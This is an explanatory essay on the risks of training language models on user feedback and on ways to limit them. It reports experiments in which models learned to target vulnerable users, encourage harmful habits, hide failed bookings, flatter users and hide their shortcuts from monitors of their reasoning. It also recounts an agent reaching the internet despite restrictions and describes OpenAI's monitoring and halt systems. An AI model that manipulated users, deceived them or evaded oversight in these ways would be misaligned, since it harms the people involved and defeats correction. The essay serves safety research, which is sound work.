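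In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also shifted readers' interests faster and further. The researchers built the simulation so that seeing a topic increased interest in it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much real readers change, but it does suggest a risk in repeated A/B testing. A company that always keeps the winning version is also selecting among systems, and if its tests last long enough for users to change, it may select for versions that change them.

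### Preferences that depend on earlier actions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's state of mind as well, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions. If h₁ and h₂ are the person's states at two successive steps, the total score is

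R(s₁, a₁; h₁) + R(s₂, a₂; h₂), where h₂ depends on a₁

The first action affects the total score twice, because it receives its own score and also influences the person's state of mind when they score the second action.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates them at first and scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one +100. If showing nothing scores zero, n rounds of conspiracy theories earn

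−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

From the third round onwards, the system's score is higher if it has converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that when a system can permanently change a person's state, it will always do so if it plans far enough ahead and the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it.

Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, a system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because it erodes readers' trust in the site over time.

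### Whose judgement should count

Stopping the converted Bob from doing the scoring would not fully solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts and found a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each step | Rewards converting Bob if there is time to recover the initial loss |
| The person's at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
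| The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, and would keep a Bob who already believed in conspiracies from changing his mind |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| The person's at each step, with any influence on them forbidden | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The person's at the next step only | Rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
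| That of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| That of every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the result to inaction or be indifferent | Often permits only inaction, as with Bob |

Recommenders trained on clicks come close to the first of these rules. Training on thumbs-up ratings from the end of a chat is closer to the second, because users give them in whatever state of mind the conversation has produced.

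The mathematics does not determine which influence is acceptable. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a reluctant pupil who comes to love mathematics through a tutor's influence, which most people would want. A rule strict enough to protect Bob would also prevent the tutor from helping the pupil.

These cases are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without settling which of a person's changing preferences should count.

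### Four simulated services

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns from users whose ratings can reward harm. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users.

In each round, the model held 160 conversations per setting, and a simulated user scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. They trained the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

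| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat with users tempted by a harmful habit | Approval of the habit | To encourage gambling, drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking tickets with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
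| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep track of the stock so that nobody would notice.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had shown almost none outside the advice setting. The training method only reinforced the highest-rated of the replies the model happened to produce, and had no special means of searching for manipulative ones.

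Of the four settings, only the advice setting closely matches Carroll's mathematics. There, the model's reply affects what the user does, which affects the user's later ratings. In the other three, the model mostly exploits weaknesses that users already have, such as wanting approval or being unable to see that a booking failed. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" to distinguish it from changing the user's preferences. The two can occur together. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies earned higher ratings and made people surer that they were in the right.

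### How the model found vulnerable users

Most people who ask a therapist for help would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only a small share of users who would. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as making their own decisions.

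Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and to advise everyone else appropriately. It gave opposite advice in two cases that differed only in the notes about the user's character.

In another test, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes did not mention gullibility and differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to tell the two groups apart by colour, and did so faster than when the notes described their character. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

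In a further test, the opening information was the same for both groups, so the model could identify vulnerable users only from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. People who would never have rewarded the harmful advice received it because the model had misclassified them as vulnerable.

### Why the average hardly changes

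Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. If 2% of users can be won over, and a harmful reply raises the average score each of them gives by 0.5, the overall average rises by only

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

An approval rate of 80% would rise to 81%. In an A/B test with 1,000 ratings for each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points, too large for anyone to notice the change. With 100,000 ratings for each version, the margin would be about 0.35 points and the change would be detectable, but it would look like a small improvement. Breaking down the results by group might not help, because the vulnerable users would look like the most satisfied ones.

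Training can still pick up the difference. In a conversation with a vulnerable user, the harmful reply scores 0.5 more than the good one, and training pushes the model towards the harmful reply by that full amount. Only one conversation in 50 involves such a user, which slows the learning but doesn't weaken the incentive in those conversations.

This works only if the model can distinguish vulnerable users from others. Suppose everyone else would score the harmful reply 0.5 lower. If the model gave it to all users, the average score would change by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, so training would discourage it. The harmful reply raises the expected score only when the probability that a user is vulnerable exceeds 50%. Because only 2% of users are vulnerable, reaching that probability would require a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A memory of many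 earlier conversations might contain such a clue even if a single message does not.

A small group can also steer a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread incorrect information through a model's responses.

### Why safety training and filtering sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour did not fall much.

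The safety examples improved the model's results on standard tests, which made the remaining harm harder to detect. These tests were already poor at finding it. Models trained on harmful feedback often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. The tests did not include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

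The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users may never notice this kind of deception, whereas they will eventually discover that a booking was not made.

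The judge could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deception, but it still missed the subtler deceptive replies. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still become harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its motives before replying to a user who was thinking of taking methamphetamine to get through a week of work. When the notes described a dependent user, it wrote that the drug would help him keep his job. When they described someone open to other ways of coping, it wrote about the dangers of relapse. In both cases it presented the advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches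 its answer, so these responses do not show that the model intended to manipulate. But an overseer who looked only for openly bad motives would usually have found none.

### Simulated users and other models

Real users may not behave like these simulated ones. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful step always had a good experience afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They argue that overall realism matters less given the 2% result, because a few real users who reward harmful replies would be enough. That is a good argument that the danger exists, but it doesn't show how many such users there are or how easily a model could identify them.

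The original model was also small and is now old. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, training 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of three of the settings. Half the simulated users were vulnerable.

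Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in the advice (+0.81) and political (+0.72) settings. Telling the models in the advice setting that they were therapists removed the correlation there. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting that a user is looking for approval.

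This study provides stronger evidence than the first that safety training helps. Two models without it exploited therapy users far more than safety-trained models of the same size. The training methods may partly explain the difference between the studies. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from behaviour it produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the best ten of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to be reinforced.

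Early tests can still be misleading. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no extra exploitation of vulnerable therapy users for the first half of training, then showed more of it than the two smallest models in its family. This follow-up used models from families no newer than the one Williams and colleagues started with, so it provides little evidence about current systems.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used somewhat newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a different task. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and learned from the ones that simulated audiences preferred. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell. In Qwen's posts, disinformation rose from 1.7%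 to as much as 4.8%.

El and Zou also checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training for simulated approval can therefore also increase approval from real people. The same training raised the share of pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.3% to 2.6%, an increase few buyers would notice.

None of these experiments used a model close to the size of today's leading ones. The evidence from larger models comes from companies that trained them on real users' reactions.

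### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter model partly on the heart emojis that people gave its chatbot. Meta chose hearts because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would get one, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

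They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Meta chose hearts as a training signal because hearts predicted that users would return. But people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

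Han and colleagues work for Meta and favour the method they were presenting, so their account of its faults is fairly credible. They found these faults by reading replies, since the count of hearts showed only an improvement. The 28% increase in hearts amounted to about 280 more per million prompts.

The study did not look for manipulation of vulnerable users. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where such users may be more common, but the clearest change the researchers saw was a more cheerful tone.

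### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows how a company can miss a change that affects nearly all its users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and the new thumbs-based reward signal. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

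Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had previously discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the model because it gave more weight to favourable quantitative results than to a few testers' concerns.

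The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

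OpenAI attributes only part of the problem to user feedback. It initially assessed that each change "may have played a part" and that together they had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI had first said, less specifically, that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

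Neither statement includes a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that signal contributed. The company also had an incentive to describe the episode as an honest mistake that it quickly corrected. But it also admitted overruling its own testers, which it is unlikely to have made up.

OpenAI's account of the episode fits the explanation that people tend to rate agreement highly and training gave that tendency too much weight. This is simpler than the idea that GPT-4o changed its users' preferences to earn better ratings, which the episode does not show.

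User feedback also helped to expose the fault. OpenAI monitored it, among other signals, after the release and thanked the users who had spoken up. Someone who complains that the model now praises everything has noticed a pattern across many answers, which is much closer to what an overseer does than rating a single answer.

Those complaints were possible because the flattery was obvious and widespread. If the update had flattered only the 2% of users most likely to welcome it, the rest would have seen nothing wrong, and the people it harmed would have had little reason to complain.

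## Limiting what a system may learn and how fast

A company can learn from its users' reactions without letting every reaction change the model. It can limit how far an update moves the model, leave some feedback out of training, or hold back a new version until people have examined it. Each restriction also blocks some useful learning, and a badly placed one can do harm. In one Google training run, a penalty that reached a model's written reasoning more than tripled the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention.

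### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier model they trust. With this penalty, the objective given earlier for Cursor's Tab becomes

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)] − β E[D(π_θ ‖ π₀)]

Here π₀ is the trusted model and β is the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two models respond in the same situation:

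D(π_θ ‖ π₀) = Σ π_θ(a | s) log[π_θ(a | s) / π₀(a | s)], summed over all possible responses a

The divergence is zero if each response is as likely from the new model as from the trusted one, and large if the new model often gives responses that the trusted one almost never gives.

If training finds the best solution to this objective, the new model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | s) × exp(R(s, a)/β). Suppose the trusted model flatters a user in 10% of replies, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 more than an honest one. Flattery then rises to about 15% of replies with β = 1 and 94% with β = 0.1.

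The penalty would limit the spread of a good behavior just as strongly. If the trusted model warned about a dangerous drug combination in only 10% of the relevant conversations, and users rewarded the warning by the same 0.5, a heavy penalty would keep the new rate near 15% too.

A limit on the average divergence can also miss harm to a small group. If a model raises its rate of flattery from 10% to 94% of replies, but only for the 2% of users who reward it, the divergence is about 1.96 in their conversations but only 0.04 on average. The average would be the same if flattery had risen from 10% to about 19% for everyone.

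A company that retrains every few hours also has to choose which model to use as π₀. If it uses the previous checkpoint each time, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. With β = 1, each full round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.65, so 14 rounds would raise its probability from 10% to 99%. A fixed reference would hold the probability at 15%, but would also penalize every improvement made since.

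### Removing the reward for influencing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, address a narrower problem, the reward a system can gain by changing people. Their method marks part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate" and rewards the system only for effects that do not pass through that part.

Bob, who comes to like conspiracy theories after seeing one, shows how this works. In the ordinary objective, his later scores depend on h₂, the state of mind that the system's first action produced. A path-specific objective replaces h₂ with h₂⁰, the state he would have been in if the system had taken a neutral action instead:

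R(s₁, a₁; h₁) + R(s₂, a₂; h₂⁰)

If Bob had never seen a conspiracy theory, he would score each one −100. Under those scores, showing him n of them earns −100n instead of the 100(n − 2) it earns under the ordinary objective, so the system does better by showing nothing.

The system could still convert Bob by accident, because the objective removes the reward for doing so without penalising the result. The company also has to estimate how Bob would have reacted if he had been given the neutral option. It could give that option to similar users, but they would get a worse service and would reveal only average reactions. A maths tutor trained this way would also not be rewarded for getting a reluctant pupil interested in the subject.

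*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", in which the system learns only from the immediate reward for each step and an overseer's judgement of whether the step is good for the long run. Rewards from later steps do not count towards earlier ones.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward if it passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the program's later success did not add to the reward for writing weak tests, and the model did not learn to write them.

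Systems trained with MONA miss good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good in advance. For example, an odd first step that leads to a much better program earns no extra reward unless the overseer sees how it helps. MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as a flattering reply that wins approval immediately. If the overseer is a user who approves almost everything, the approval adds very little information.

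### Feedback that never reaches training

Delayed ratings help when users learn only later whether an answer was good, but they work poorly with rapid updates. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues. If Cursor waited a week for each rating, the rating would apply to a version about 34 checkpoints old.

The company could instead train on quick reactions and use later ones only as a check. It might ask a random sample of users a week later whether the work had held up. If quick ratings rose while the later answers became less favorable, the model would probably have learned to please people without helping them more.

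A check on whether a model has learned to flatter users needs a different kind of feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it trains on. Setting aside a tenth of those ratings would not work, because people who reward flattery in the other nine tenths will reward it in this tenth too. The company has to keep that other feedback out of training, even though it may be the best training data the company has.

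Feedback kept out of training can still lose its value if the company uses it to choose which version to release. Suppose 14 versions are equally good and the company releases the one with the best survey result. By luck alone, that version will on average score about 1.7 standard errors above its true quality. Repeated selection can also favour versions that please the people who answer surveys. Requiring every version to meet a minimum standard has less of this effect than always choosing the top scorer.

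### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. Google avoids penalising this reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates why with a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

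For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it would have taken about 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. But an overseer who tracked only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The totals are approximate because the 26% figure is based on signs of hacking, not confirmed cases.

Suppose a model gains reward g by taking a shortcut and loses p if it mentions the shortcut. It then receives g − p for an open shortcut, g for a silent one, and 0 for no shortcut. Since the silent shortcut earns the most reward, the penalty gives the model no reason to stop taking shortcuts that it can keep quiet about.

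In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the fall, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in another model. Google also had little to gain from publicising its own training mistake.

A model's written reasoning helps an overseer only while training does not reward the model for making that reasoning look innocent. Once the reward depends on the reasoning, training can change what the model writes without changing how it behaves.

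### Approvals, interruptions and clarifying questions

Training can make a model's clarifying questions an unreliable sign that a request is unclear. This happened with Composer, which learned to ask them as a way to avoid risky edits.

The same conclusion is a fairly strong inference for approvals. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved more than twice as many unsafe requests when the prompt did not explain the consequence. An agent that is rewarded for approvals and can write its own prompts could therefore gain by leaving out the explanation. It could also earn more approvals by proposing safer actions, and no one could tell from the approval rate alone which it had done.

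The inference is weaker for interruptions, because they depend on whether the user is watching. An agent penalised for each interruption might make fewer mistakes, but it might also learn to complete risky steps quickly or keep its progress messages vague. Either way, the company would see fewer interruptions.

Dropping every interrupted session from the training data would create another loophole. When Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, Composer learned to break calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An agent could similarly learn to provoke an interruption when a task was going badly. It would be safer to keep the session and score the work another way, such as by testing the finished code, without rewarding or penalizing the interruption itself.

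People can still learn from interruptions. Herrmann describes a plant operator who doubts an AI system's warning that a pump needs replacing. The operator can temporarily raise the level of pressure fluctuation that triggers a warning, then check whether the system would still have caught past pump failures. If it would have, there is a good case for making the change permanent.

A software company could handle interruptions in much the same way, by having engineers investigate a cluster of them and fix the cause. This takes more staff time than automatic training and uses fewer of the corrections. Some of the original pressure also remains, because engineers who keep adjusting the training until users stop interrupting may produce an agent that hides its mistakes better.

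### Releasing a version to a few people first

A staged release starts with employees or a small share of users, so that a fault reaches fewer people. OpenAI describes using this approach with a model that works on long tasks. When the model got around restrictions on outside access, the company paused internal use of it, built tests from the incidents and redesigned the monitoring.

Small trials often miss rare faults. If one conversation in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, a trial of 3,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of including at least one such case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 conversations, and someone still has to recognise the problem when it appears.

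After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers may write more useful complaints than people who are randomly assigned a new version. They may also be more experienced and less vulnerable than the average user, in which case a model that flatters only dependent users could pass the alpha phase.

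A staged release could preserve some of the speed of learning. A company might give each new checkpoint to 5% of users and a version reviewed weekly to everyone else. Feedback from the first group would be fresh, but the company would get only a twentieth as much of it, and Cursor's method needs large batches. Those users would also bear most of the risk, so the company should ask their permission first.

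Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. These might suit their users better, but fewer people would be able to notice a fault in each one.

### Signing off and rolling back

A person could approve every update before release. At Cursor's rate of one checkpoint every five hours, that would mean about 1,750 decisions a year. The reviewer would see a long run of harmless updates, much like a programmer answering permission prompts, and might stop looking closely.

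Reviewers also cannot see what a model has learned by reading its weights, but they can read test results and sample conversations. They would probably learn most from cases where the old and new versions behave very differently, because a random sample of conversations could easily miss a change that affects 2% of users.

Sign-off works only if the reviewer can stop the release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. The safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress.

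OpenAI then committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", a principle that would be hard to follow with nearly five launches a day.

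Rollback limits the damage when a review fails, if the company has kept a good version and can identify it. Suppose a fault appeared in one of the last 15 saved versions and remained in every later one. If engineers had a reliable test for the fault, they could find the first faulty version in at most four tests by checking the middle version, discarding half the candidates and repeating. Without such a test, they might have to guess or go back much further than necessary.

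They would also have to remove or rescore the feedback the faulty versions collected, or the next round of training might reintroduce the fault. Restoring the model would not undo the effects it had already had. Bob would still believe the conspiracy theories, and any email the agent had sent would still be in someone's inbox.

### Fourteen versions in three days

The GPT-4o fault took about three days to recognise. A company that produces a checkpoint every five hours could release 14 more versions in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

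Slower updates reduce this risk but leave existing faults in place longer. To illustrate both effects with invented numbers, suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks an hour. In the first case, it already gets 5% of them wrong because of a fault users complain about, and each update removes a fifth of the remaining errors. In the second, a new version gets 1% of tasks wrong because of a fault users reward, each update adds another percentage point, and nobody notices for 72 hours.

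| Time between updates | Bad tasks until learning removes the old fault | Bad tasks before anyone notices the new fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1,250 | 5,550 |
| 1 day | 6,000 | 1,440 |
| 3 days | 18,000 | 720 |

Moving from five-hour to daily updates adds 4,750 bad tasks in the first case and prevents 4,110 in the second. If all errors are equally serious, five-hour updates are better as long as faults of the first kind are at least 87% as common as faults of the second. If the new fault makes the model encourage drug use and the old one makes it misformat code, daily updates are better even when the new kind is much rarer.

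The example assumes that every update changes the model by the same amount. A daily update based on a whole day's data might change it more, which would narrow the gap between the rows.

Noticing the fault sooner helps more than slowing the updates. If the company recognised the new fault after 12 hours instead of 72, the five-hour cycle would produce only 210 bad tasks. The number falls steeply because the fault has less time to cause errors and fewer updates in which to grow.

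A company with a slow training cycle can still act quickly on a fault it has identified, as OpenAI did by changing GPT-4o's system prompt. Fast learning has a clearer advantage with the many small faults that users react to but no engineer has identified.

### Stopping a training job and stopping a public model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. Much of what the company has announced this year applies to research.

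In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a monitoring procedure for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

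An incident the following month showed how such a procedure can fail. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert came about 12 minutes after a training agent first reached an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

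OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system the company announced on 9 November, which stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. A job must request permission each time it uses the model, and once staff or an automated monitor marks the job for stopping, the system refuses its next request. The stop can be delayed because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

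The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI's August targets allowed up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm. If both stages waited for people, a job could run for about an hour before the halt order, although the monitor can also pause a job by itself.

| Procedure | Applies to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
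| Behaviour review, 2025 | New versions for the public | Can block a launch on testers' judgement |
| 30-minute rule, August 2026 | Training and evaluations with tools | Pauses activity that staff cannot clear |
| Safety documentation, September 2026 | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Sets out why it is safe to continue |
| Control Room, November 2026 | All frontier research jobs | Stops a job within 35 seconds of a decision |

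The third row partly describes an aim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing such a run. It says the company is still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence.

Control Room does not cover ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网's account of the announcement, OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system and have their own procedures for taking a model down and handling emergencies. The August monitors also look for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, rather than a model gradually becoming more flattering, which was the problem with GPT-4o. A faster switch might have shortened GPT-4o's day-long rollback, but OpenAI would still have needed the three days before it to recognise the fault.
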